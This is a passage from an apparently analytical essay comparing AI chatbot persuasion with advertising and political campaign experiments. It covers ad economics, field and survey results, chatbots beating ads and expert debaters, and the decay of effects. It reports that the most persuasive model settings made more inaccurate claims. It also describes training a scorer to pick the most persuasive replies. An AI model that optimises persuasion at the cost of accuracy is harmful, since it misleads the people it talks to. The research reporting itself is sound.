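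Clicks are closer to buying, but they probably overstate the gain. In the Google experiments, a campaign that raised visits by 10% typically raised conversions by only about 5%, because the people an ad brings in are less keen to buy than those who would have come anyway. Suppose the largest gain above carried over fully to sales, so that AI made an ad's effect 50% larger. Lewis and Rao's representative campaign would then raise sales by about 53 cents per person instead of 35, and its return would rise from 25% to 88%. That would be a large improvement for advertisers, but the effect would grow only from 0.005 to 0.007 standard deviations, so premise 1 would be about as true as before.

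### The same 35 cents by different yardsticks

The original 35 cents already shows how much depends on the choice of unit.

| Yardstick | Size of the 35-cent effect |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations of sales | 0.0047 |
| Share of the variation in sales that the ads explain | about 0.0005% |
| Increase in average sales | 5% |
| Return on investment | 25% |
| Extra sales per million people | $350,000 |

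The top two rows make advertising look weak and the other three make it look effective, though all five are accurate. The return is the least stable of these measures. Lewis and colleagues point out that if gross profit were 40% of sales instead of half, the same campaign would only break even, although the ads would have changed people's behaviour just as much.

Standardised effects and percentage lifts also depend, less obviously, on how many people would have bought the product anyway. Two campaigns might each win over one person in 6,000. If 0.1% of people would have bought the product without the first campaign, it raises purchases by 17%, or 0.005 SD. If 10% would have bought it without the second, the lift is under 0.2% and the standardised effect is about 0.0006 SD. Both campaigns persuade the same share of people, but the lifts differ by a factor of 100 and the standardised effects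 by a factor of nine.

The share of people who act differently is therefore more useful than either for a comparison with AI persuasion. It means the same thing for a purchase and a vote, and erratic spending by customers doesn't make it smaller. Its weakness is that winning over someone who was about to buy counts as much as winning over someone who was set against the product. Studies of attitudes have no obvious equivalent, because a person can move three points on a scale without doing anything differently. Comparing 0.005 SD of spending with 0.4 SD of opinion, as in the tram example, means comparing two outcomes as well as two methods of persuasion.

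Small effects can also add up. American advertisers spend about $500 per person each year. Lewis and Rao calculate that, for this to pay, ads must bring advertisers $4 to $6 in additional sales per person per day, or several thousand dollars per household per year. They leave open whether ads do. Part of any such gain would come from rivals, as companies' ads offset each other, so total consumer spending could rise by much less. But the calculation shows that an industry can have a large combined influence on what people buy even if no single campaign has a noticeable effect on anyone.

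### Why a cheap contact has a small effect

A good display ad costs about half a cent each time it appears. In Lewis and Rao's example, a sale brings in $30 of profit, so the advertiser breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 buys because of the ad ($30 ÷ $0.005 = 6,000).

Now suppose the ad does ten times better and wins over one viewer in 600. Each half-cent spent brings in five cents, so the advertiser buys more ads. These go to less likely buyers or to people who have already seen the ad, and are less effective than a first showing to a likely buyer. Competitors with similar products notice the opportunity and bid up the price of ads. The extra profit shrinks until another ad is barely worth buying. Lewis and colleagues put this informally: "since ads are cheap, the impact of each ad view should be small".

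A perfect advertising market would thus produce the tiny effects in premise 1. The market in the studies above works less well, since eBay and most of the television brands paid more than their ads were worth. When advertisers overpay, an ad's effect is even smaller than you would infer from its price.

The sceptic has good evidence that a glance at an ordinary banner ad has little effect. If a glance could persuade one person in ten to buy something that earns the advertiser $30 in profit, advertisers would pay up to $3 each time they showed the ad, and nobody pays close to that. But both the low price and the small effect are for a brief contact that most people ignore. Even the best AI-made ads in the table above got no click at least 96 times out of 100. We can't infer from the price of a glance what an hour of someone's attention would do, so that price sets no upper limit on the effect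 of longer or more expensive kinds of persuasion.

### An ad campaign and a ten-minute conversation

If a person looks at each of the representative campaign's 20 to 100 ads for a full second, which is a generous assumption, the campaign gets 20 to 100 seconds of their attention over two weeks. A ten-minute conversation gets 600 seconds all at once, six to 30 times as much.

Television narrows this gap. Lewis and Rao estimate that a typical display campaign costs about as much as showing each person one 30-second television ad a day. Over two weeks that comes to seven minutes of airtime, compared with ten minutes for the conversation. However, few viewers watch every second, and those who do see the same ad 14 times. They have probably taken in everything in it by the fifth showing, while a conversation can keep introducing new points until it ends.

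The costs are harder to compare because someone has to supply the time. A ten-minute text chat might come to 2,000 words. At Schneier on Security's 2023 price for GPT-4, the computing would cost perhaps ten cents, and prices have fallen since. That is less than the 14-cent ad campaign. If the company has to pay people to take part, though, at $15 an hour, their time adds another $2.50. A human seller costs more again. Using these rough figures, and $30 of profit per sale, the share of people that each contact must win over to break even is:

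| Contact | Cost per person | Share who must buy because of it |
|---|---|---|
| One display ad | half a cent | 1 in 6,000 |
| Two-week display campaign | 14 cents | 1 in 214 |
| Ten-minute AI chat with a volunteer | 10 cents | 1 in 300 |
| Ten-minute AI chat with a paid participant | $2.60 | about 1 in 12 |
| Twenty minutes of a salesperson's time at $30 an hour | $10 | 1 in 3 |

The last column shows the effect each method would need, and a conversation that has to win over one person in 12 may fail to do so. But if every dollar bought the same amount of persuasion, however it was spent, the paid conversations would have about 18 times the ad campaign's effect per person, purely because they cost 18 times as much per person. A forecaster with data only on ad campaigns would then conclude that persuasion was weak.

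In the volunteer's row, unusually, a long contact costs as little as a short one. If enough people chose to have such conversations, a company could profit from them while persuading very few of them, and it could also persuade far more people per dollar than any advertiser in these studies. The result depends on how many people volunteer and how much the chat persuades them, and advertising data contain little on either.

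### Would advertisers have bought longer contact if it worked?

A natural objection is that companies have been free to buy longer contact for a century. If ten minutes of conversation were so much more persuasive than a banner, they would have moved their money there. They still buy banners, which suggests that conversation isn't worth the price.

Car dealers, insurers, software firms and drug makers all pay people to speak with customers one at a time, and political campaigns send canvassers to voters' doors. In most of these cases, a single success is valuable. A soft-drink maker that earns a dollar on a bottle could not recover the cost of a $10 conversation even if every listener bought one, unless the conversation created a customer for years. It buys television ads because conversation is too expensive, so the objection is wrong to treat that choice as evidence that conversation persuades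 poorly.

However, sales forces are only moderate evidence that conversation works well. Shapiro and colleagues found companies that kept buying television ads at a loss, and companies may be equally wrong about their salespeople. Selection is a problem here too, since someone who walks into a car showroom was already thinking about buying a car. Salespeople also negotiate prices, arrange loans and answer practical questions, and some of their sales come from that work rather than from changing anyone's mind. Canvassing is even weaker evidence, given how small Barnes thought its effects were.

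The objection is stronger when applied to the customer. A cheap AI model removes the $10 wage, which was the soft-drink maker's reason for not talking to people. But the conversation still takes ten minutes of the customer's time, and most people would not spend that long discussing a soft drink.

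## Political advertising as the closer comparison

Most of the worry about AI persuasion concerns opinions and votes rather than soft drinks, and most experiments on it ask participants what they think of a policy or a candidate. Political ads aim at the same outcomes, so they are a better reference class than ads for shops. They also suit the most useful yardstick, the share of people who act differently: if one voter in 100 switches to a candidate, that candidate's support rises by one percentage point. (When voters are evenly split, the SD of the vote is 50 points, so one point is 0.02 SD.)

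Researchers have tested political ads in both field experiments and survey experiments with forced exposure. Comparing the results can give a rough idea of how much a persuasive effect shrinks between a survey and ordinary life.

### What campaigns achieve in ordinary life

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns, mostly randomised experiments, with nine of their own. The earlier studies covered mail, phone calls and canvassing, plus a few television and online ads. Where possible, they used the effect on people the campaign actually reached. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades one voter in 800, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

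We can learn more about AI from the nine new studies, because they tested conversation. Working America, a canvassing organisation, first recruited voters by mail for an online survey on many topics. Its canvassers then visited them at home with either a persuasive script or a placebo script. Both scripts began the same way, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had answered the door. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. Across four experiments, the average effect in the last two months of the 2016 campaign was about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of two points.

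The same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so incompetent canvassing doesn't explain the 2016 result. Voters in 2016 talked face to face with a person who addressed their main concern, and on average they didn't change their minds. Conversation therefore doesn't always succeed where ads fail. But a doorstep script is a limited kind of conversation, and a model that can answer any objection at length might do better.

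Some practitioners think that field experiments understate the effects of advertising because the doses are too small. One pollster compared such experiments to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, while withholding them from a random control group. The platforms could identify about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and those people got an average of 754 ads each. At one second per ad, that comes to more than 12 minutes. The campaign cost $4.46 per person, about 30 times as much as Lewis and Rao's representative retail campaign.

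The ads' estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Allowing for the 40% of people whom the platforms could not identify, the effect among those reached was probably no more than half a point in either direction. Acronym designed the ads to change whom people voted for, but the researchers could observe only whether they voted, so the experiment provides strong evidence about turnout and almost no direct evidence about persuasion.

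The advertising may also have had opposite effects on the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. However, Aggarwal and colleagues added this comparison to their plan after seeing early-voting data, where the pattern turned out to be strongest, so the result deserves less confidence than the 4% figure alone would justify.

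*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Meta hid all political ads from a random subset of volunteers for six weeks before the 2020 election and showed them other ads instead. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw 132 political ads on average. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of Trump. The confidence intervals for opinions of Trump excluded effects larger than 0.024 SD.

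The result for votes is less conclusive. People mostly saw ads from their own party, so the researchers estimated how many votes the ads gained each party among its own supporters. Their best estimate for Facebook was equivalent to one person in 100 switching from the other side, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about two in 100. If both parties' ads worked this well, the gains would largely cancel out and the election result would hardly change.

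Effects that small could still have justified the cost, as with the retailers. Presidential ads cost about 2.5 cents per showing, and the data are compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000, counting a switch between candidates as two. An earlier study of television ads estimated about six net votes for the same amount. Also, only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. The effect of a campaign's advertising is therefore a poor measure of the most persuasion the campaign could achieve, for much the same reason as it is for a retailer.

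### Ads that everyone watches

Presidential campaign ads have little effect even when people are made to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 campaign. Each week, the researchers showed a representative sample of Americans either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad. More than nine in ten of those shown a campaign ad said afterwards that they had seen one. The ads moved opinions of the candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The researchers looked for kinds of ads or viewers with much larger effects and found little sign of any. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to sway than party supporters.

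*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much larger collection of experiments. Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns, supplied every suitable experiment it had run for Democratic and other left-leaning groups in 2018 and 2020, so nobody could leave out disappointing results. The archive covers 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. In 2020 the average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in races lower on the ballot. In 2018, when almost all the ads were for lower offices, the average was 2.3 points. The 2018 estimate is less reliable because people who hadn't seen a campaign ad were more likely to answer "no opinion", and the analysis drops those answers.

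The archive also bears on premise 2. Unlike the retailers, these campaigns got quick and fairly cheap feedback on which ads changed minds. That feedback is useful because some ads work better than others. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects is about half the average effect, and none of the theories they tried reliably predicted which ads would do best. In their simulations, a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend wins about 40,000 votes if it tests its ads and 25,000 if it doesn't.

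Testing can only choose among existing ads. In the 2020 presidential race, ads had an average effect of 0.85 points, with a standard deviation of 0.34. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 100 ads would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, with an effect of about 1.7 points. Campaigns pay roughly $15,000 to produce an ad, and AI could make 100 of them for far less. But unless the AI's ads were much better than people's, perfect testing would only double a small effect.

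The topic can make a much bigger difference. In the chatbot studies by Chen and colleagues, described in the next section, some participants watched ads on less familiar policies. Such ads can move answers to a policy question by 6 to 14 points, roughly 7 to 16 times the effect of a presidential ad, also under forced exposure. Part of the gap comes from the outcome measured, since a loyal Democrat or Republican can agree with a proposal on an obscure policy without abandoning their party, but can't change their vote without doing so. Still, video ads evidently can persuade viewers who don't already have a firm view.

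### Why campaigns persuade so few people

The null results near general elections are probably mainly due to voters having already made up their minds. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have heard most of what they care to remember about the candidates, and most of them vote by party label. Campaign contact persuades people in primaries and ballot measures, where they have no such label to go by. An accidental comparison in North Carolina also fits this explanation. Canvassers there made their case on the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about two other contests. The leaflets raised support by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court and by 3.5 points in the partisan race for governor, though only the larger effect was clearly distinguishable from chance.

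An AI model arguing about a presidential candidate in October would face the same voters, with the same loyalties, as a campaign ad. A few might be persuadable. In Ohio, Working America used its own experiments to find voters who seemed persuadable, and canvassing them appeared to shift the presidential vote by almost 3 points, although this follow-up wasn't a randomised experiment. A model could persuade more people on an unfamiliar policy, but so could an ad. Any difference between a chatbot's effect on a little-known policy and an ad's effect on a presidential vote is therefore mostly due to the topics.

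Inattention is a separate problem. When Acronym's video ads appeared on a screen, only 53% played for even two seconds with at least half the picture visible. A model that posts in people's feeds or messages strangers will have the same trouble, though someone who opens a chatbot to ask a question is already paying attention. But inattention can't explain why canvassing failed in 2016 or why presidential ads do so little in surveys, because the people in those studies did hear the message.

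Another common explanation is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. This could explain why huge spending on both sides leaves an election result unchanged, but as Kalla and Broockman point out, it can't explain a null result in an experiment that assigns individuals at random. The rival doesn't know who is in the treatment group, so it can't aim its reply at them, and both groups hear its side equally.

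Rival messages might also saturate voters, so that one more message makes no difference, but the evidence for this is weaker. Canvassing worked in hard-fought primaries, and most voters in the 2016 experiments had no visit from another canvasser. Coppock and colleagues found that ads had about the same effect in battleground states, where people see many more of them, as elsewhere.

Opposing uses of AI could also cancel out, which would limit their net effect. If two parties used equally persuasive models on similar numbers of people, many individuals might change their minds while each party's total support stayed the same. But that requires a rough balance between the two sides, and an assistant that millions of people consult every day might have no rival with the same access to them.

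The last cause is decay. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the effect of the same contact at different times. The effects are in percentage points, and only those in the first results column are clearly different from zero.

| Contact | Early contact, measured soon afterwards | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
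| Television ads, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

These voters may have forgotten the message, or the approaching election may have brought them back to their usual party. The television ads suggest that forgetting is at least part of the explanation, since their effect faded within a week, many months before the vote. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) describes a field experiment in which 31,404 voters got three weeks of television ads about immigration or discrimination against transgender people. Voters remembered the ads, but three of the four had minimal influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day after the ads stopped.

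Decay would also limit the effect of a single conversation with an AI, unless conversations leave a more lasting impression than ads. It would matter less for an assistant that people use daily, because it could repeat its case at almost no cost. A campaign can also try to persuade people just before they decide, but in a general election that is when voters are hardest to move.

### How much an ad's effect shrinks outside a survey

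The 2020 presidential race allows the most direct estimate, because Hewitt and colleagues measured vote choice in surveys and Allcott and colleagues measured it in the field. The two studies use different units, but both convert to switches, or people who move from one candidate to the other. An effect of 0.85 points is 8.5 switches per 1,000 people. Allcott and colleagues report net votes, which change by two with each switch, so their figures need halving. They also give separate results for a broad and a narrow definition of a presidential ad.

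| What each person saw | Switches per 1,000 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One ad in a survey | 8.5 | 6.9 to 10.0 |
| One ad on Facebook, broad definition | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.37 |
| One ad on Facebook, narrow definition | 0.46 | −0.03 to 0.96 |
| Six weeks of ads on Facebook | 10 | −1 to 21 |

By these estimates, an ad in a Facebook feed has between a fiftieth and a twentieth of the effect of an ad in a survey. The true effect in the feed could be much smaller, since the field results are compatible with no effect. Even at the top of the widest interval for a single ad, it would be a ninth of the survey effect. Yet six weeks of Facebook ads may have changed about as many votes as one ad that people watched in full, so the size of the drop depends heavily on whether we count single ads or the whole campaign.

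Other field experiments can't narrow the range much. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that Facebook and Instagram ads had little effect on vote shares in Florida's 2018 midterm elections. But when Allcott and colleagues convert that result to votes per 1,000 ads, its margin of error is about 40 times as large as that of their own estimate.

The factor of 20 to 50 also has several causes. Survey participants watched a whole video and answered immediately, while Facebook users could scroll past an ad and answered after the election. The twentieth ad for a candidate probably adds less than the first. Most of the Facebook ads went to a party's own supporters, few of whom were going to vote for another party. If the three-quarters of presidential ads that had aims other than persuasion changed no votes, each persuasive ad was about four times as effective as the table implies. The factor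 would then be about 5 to 13.

Applying the same factor to policy opinions is even riskier. Dividing 6 to 14 points by 20 to 50 gives 0.1 to 0.7 points for one ad in a feed, but that assumes effects on policy opinions shrink at the same rate as effects on votes. They might shrink less, because party loyalty doesn't draw people back to their original position, or more, because an opinion formed in 30 seconds may not last, as the television ads on immigration and transgender rights suggest. Hewitt and colleagues assume in their simulations that the effects of different ads shrink in proportion between surveys and the field, and they note that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this.

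The factor probably reduces the estimate too much for a conversation that someone has chosen to have with an AI, since much of the drop in an ad's effect comes from people ignoring the ad. Canvassing is a better guide to how long a conversation's effect lasts, but the results are mixed. In the Philadelphia primary, an estimated 9 of the original 11 points remained in the last week of the campaign, though with a wide margin of error. In the Ohio Senate race, which had party labels, an effect of 6 points had disappeared by election day.

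## What a conversation with an adaptive model adds

Ads and canvassing are only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers have also had people talk with AI models and compared the effects with those of campaign ads. These experiments test premise 3 for the acceptance step, which is whether a model changes a person's mind more than an ad does once the person is paying attention. Nearly all are survey experiments with forced exposure.

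### Chatbots against campaign ads

In the first large comparison, a chatbot and a video changed opinion by about the same amount. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some of them chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, which the researchers chose because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.349.

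A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign ads on three policies. The chatbot and the ads won over equal shares of people, and the ads did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

By August 2025, newer models had taken the lead. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in all. The first tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the side they heard.

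| Position | Chatbots | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The minimum wage comparison is the weaker of the two. A technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the ad's effect from the 2025 study. They reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants, which is a big correction for groups that differed only slightly. Without that correction, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.7. The chatbots' effect was 1.5 times the ad's on immigration and between 1.4 and 2.3 times the ad's on the minimum wage.

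Better models could explain the change since the first study, but the chatbots also wrote more and had different instructions. They typed a median of fewer than 300 words per conversation in the first study and more than 600 in the later one. The first study used a prompt that told the model to build rapport, show vulnerability and listen, as some canvassers do, while half the later conversations used one that simply told the model to persuade. Other experiments, described below, suggest that the canvassing style works less well, so an older model with a different prompt might also have beaten the ads.

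The later study's second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on people who disagreed with them. Average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok to 18.7 for Claude. The experiment had no ad group, so it can't show whether the models' lead over ads was still growing.

### Presidents, prime ministers and psychedelics

Opinions about policies are easier to move than votes for president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues show how much this matters for AI. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot supporting one of two rival candidates, or one side of a ballot measure, then compared the two groups' preferences on a scale from 0 to 100.

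| Vote | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts measure on legalising psychedelics, people without strong views | 22.7 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. In Canada and Poland, a single chatbot moved people by about five points. The Massachusetts figure comes from only 193 people, and the true gap could be anywhere from 17 to 28 points.

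Preferences were firmer in the United States than in Canada or Poland. Statistical models based mainly on participants' earlier answers explained 94% of the variation in final preferences there, compared with about 80% in the other two countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so those in all three countries had a chance to guard against it.

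Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, point out that even the American effect is larger than that of the average political ad. A presidential ad watched in full moves vote choice by about 0.85 points. If chatbots had the same advantage here as on policies, where their effect was 1.4 to 2.3 times that of an ad, they would move vote choice by 1.2 to 2.0 points. In the American experiment, the share intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with his. This match is closer than one should expect from different elections and methods, and the experiment had no control group that skipped the conversation. Still, a chatbot seems to have a similar advantage over an ad whether people are easy or hard to persuade on the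 topic.

### Why conversations persuade more

Compared with a 30-second ad, a chatbot takes up more of a person's time, responds to what they write and usually supplies more facts. It may also have information about the person, and its developer can train it on earlier conversations.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested many of these differences separately. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most versions of the models moved opinion by between 6 and 12 points. The table shows how much each change added.

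| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training to choose persuasive replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first row comes closest to comparing a chatbot with an ad. The same model wrote both the message and the conversation. The message alone moved people by 6 to 7 points, and the conversation moved them about 50% more. But reading 200 words takes about a minute, and the conversations took about nine, so most of the persuasion seems to happen in the first minute of attention. The same is probably true of the campaign ads, which took a minute at most and had 43% to 71% of the chatbots' effect. A ten-minute conversation gets many times as much attention as a display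 campaign, but we shouldn't expect it to be many times as persuasive for that reason alone.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of replying to a person's own objections from the effect of the extra text. An experiment could do so by giving some people a fixed text as long as the conversation, but this one used only short messages. The replies and the extra text together added at most 3.6 points, so the replies added no more than that unless the extra text reduced persuasion.

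Chen and colleagues had a model rate transcripts of 4,790 conversations from their November experiment for ten persuasive strategies. People were persuaded less when the chatbot challenged or rebutted them. That might mean that arguing back fails, or only that chatbots argue more with people who are resisting persuasion. So there is still little direct evidence that the ability to answer objections, the most obvious difference between a conversation and an ad, makes chatbots more persuasive.

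### What the experts lacked

Human persuaders can also answer objections, so comparing them with AI is a useful way to test what else the AI adds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched British participants with either a person or a model for a text conversation about one of ten policies. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

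| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

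The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay. The limited version wrote about 55 words after a pause of about 92 seconds, as the debaters did, and its effect fell by 4.2 points to their level. It could still respond to everything the participant wrote, and its conversations had as many turns as before. Its advantage therefore came from how much it wrote and how quickly, and there is no sign that it understood people better.

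This makes "superhuman persuasion" less mysterious and perhaps less general. The contest was entirely in text, and the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute. People speak at around 150, so an expert on the phone could deliver far more of an argument in the same time and might close much of the gap. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than a world champion debater.

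### Facts, and things that look like facts

Several findings suggest that long replies work because they have room for more facts. Of the eight prompts Hackenburg and colleagues tried in the *Science* study, the most effective told the model to provide facts and evidence. Prompts based on deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

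The contest with experts fits this explanation. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the two groups shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

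However, in their 2026 comparison with campaign ads, Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but in the August experiment their gains were less than a point, well within the range of chance. The models had followed the prompt, since their conversations contained more sources and numbers.

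GPT-5 was most persuasive with the plain prompt, when it often urged people to take a concrete step, such as calling their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, but a chatbot might make such requests mainly to people who are already changing their minds. The topics may also matter, because many Americans have heard the main facts about immigration and the minimum wage, while the *Science* study included hundreds of issues that few people think about.

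The results are compatible if a persuasive conversation needs some facts but doesn't always benefit from more. Chen and colleagues also note that forbidding facts might make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the Canadian and Polish results overstate how much facts matter. Most of the evidence on the number of claims is correlational. The researchers who slowed down the AI randomised its speed and the length of its replies, which reduced the number of claims indirectly.

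The *Science* study fact-checked the claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

It is less clear that the errors themselves persuaded anyone. A model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts, but its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so this was a weak test. In the contest with experts, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' suspicions that their partner was lying were almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. A model pushed to produce many claims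 may simply make more mistakes, and readers rarely catch them.

### Personalisation and training

None of the three methods of personalisation tested in the *Science* study added more than one point to persuasion, despite the popular fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. The study gave models a participant's initial rating and written reasons, trained them on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used those details to choose between possible replies. In Poland, removing personalisation from the chatbots reduced the gap between the groups by 1.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

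One reason may be that the conversation already supplies much of what the model needs. Someone who objects to a tram line because of the cost will usually mention the cost, and a model can answer that objection without data on their age. Another may be that people respond to arguments in much the same way, so there is little to gain from choosing different arguments for each person.

Training a model to persuade has had a larger effect, at least on weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the scoring model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the average effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify, from 7.3 points to about 9.6. The smaller model, with only 8 billion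 parameters, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations gave no clear benefit.

Developers' ordinary post-training can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from seven months earlier, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers would expect about the same gain from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

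These results bear on premise 2, because the researchers had the feedback that most advertisers lack and used it to make a model more persuasive. The best combination of everything they tested moved opinion by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average version. That is close to the 60% gain in votes from testing ads in Hewitt and colleagues' simulations. The 69% may underestimate what training can do, because the scoring model could choose only among replies written under the same prompt, and because these were one research team's first attempts. Still, neither gain seems to signal the start of explosive growth in persuasive power.

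### How long the effects last

The evidence so far suggests that the effects of conversations fade in much the same way as those of ads. Conversations might still be more useful than ads if their effects lasted longer.

| Persuader | Time since persuasion | Share of the effect remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on immigration | 5 weeks | 57% | Chen and colleagues |
| Video on immigration | 5 weeks | 56% | Chen and colleagues |
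| GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Chatbots on the US election | 1 month | about a third | Vargiu and Nai |
| AI in the contest with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Humans in the same contest | 5 to 10 months | 5% | Hackenburg and colleagues |

The first two rows are the most informative because they compare a chatbot with a video in the same experiment. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, and the video's fell from 0.349 to 0.196. The effect of a conversation was no more lasting than that of a three-minute video of a teacher talking.

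In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up held about ten months after most of the conversations. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the AI's effect had kept shrinking at the rate seen in the first five weeks of the immigration study, only about 1% of it would have remained after ten months. Instead, 14% remained, which suggests that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. However, the two studies covered different topics, and the 1.9-point estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

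A lasting two-point shift from a single conversation would be impressive across a whole electorate, though it is much smaller than the figures in headlines about these studies. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but each of these follow-ups measured only what remained after one brief conversation.

### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a chatbot takes no effort, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether people who agree would also act differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with nearly 15,000 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or voting reform. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the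 petition.

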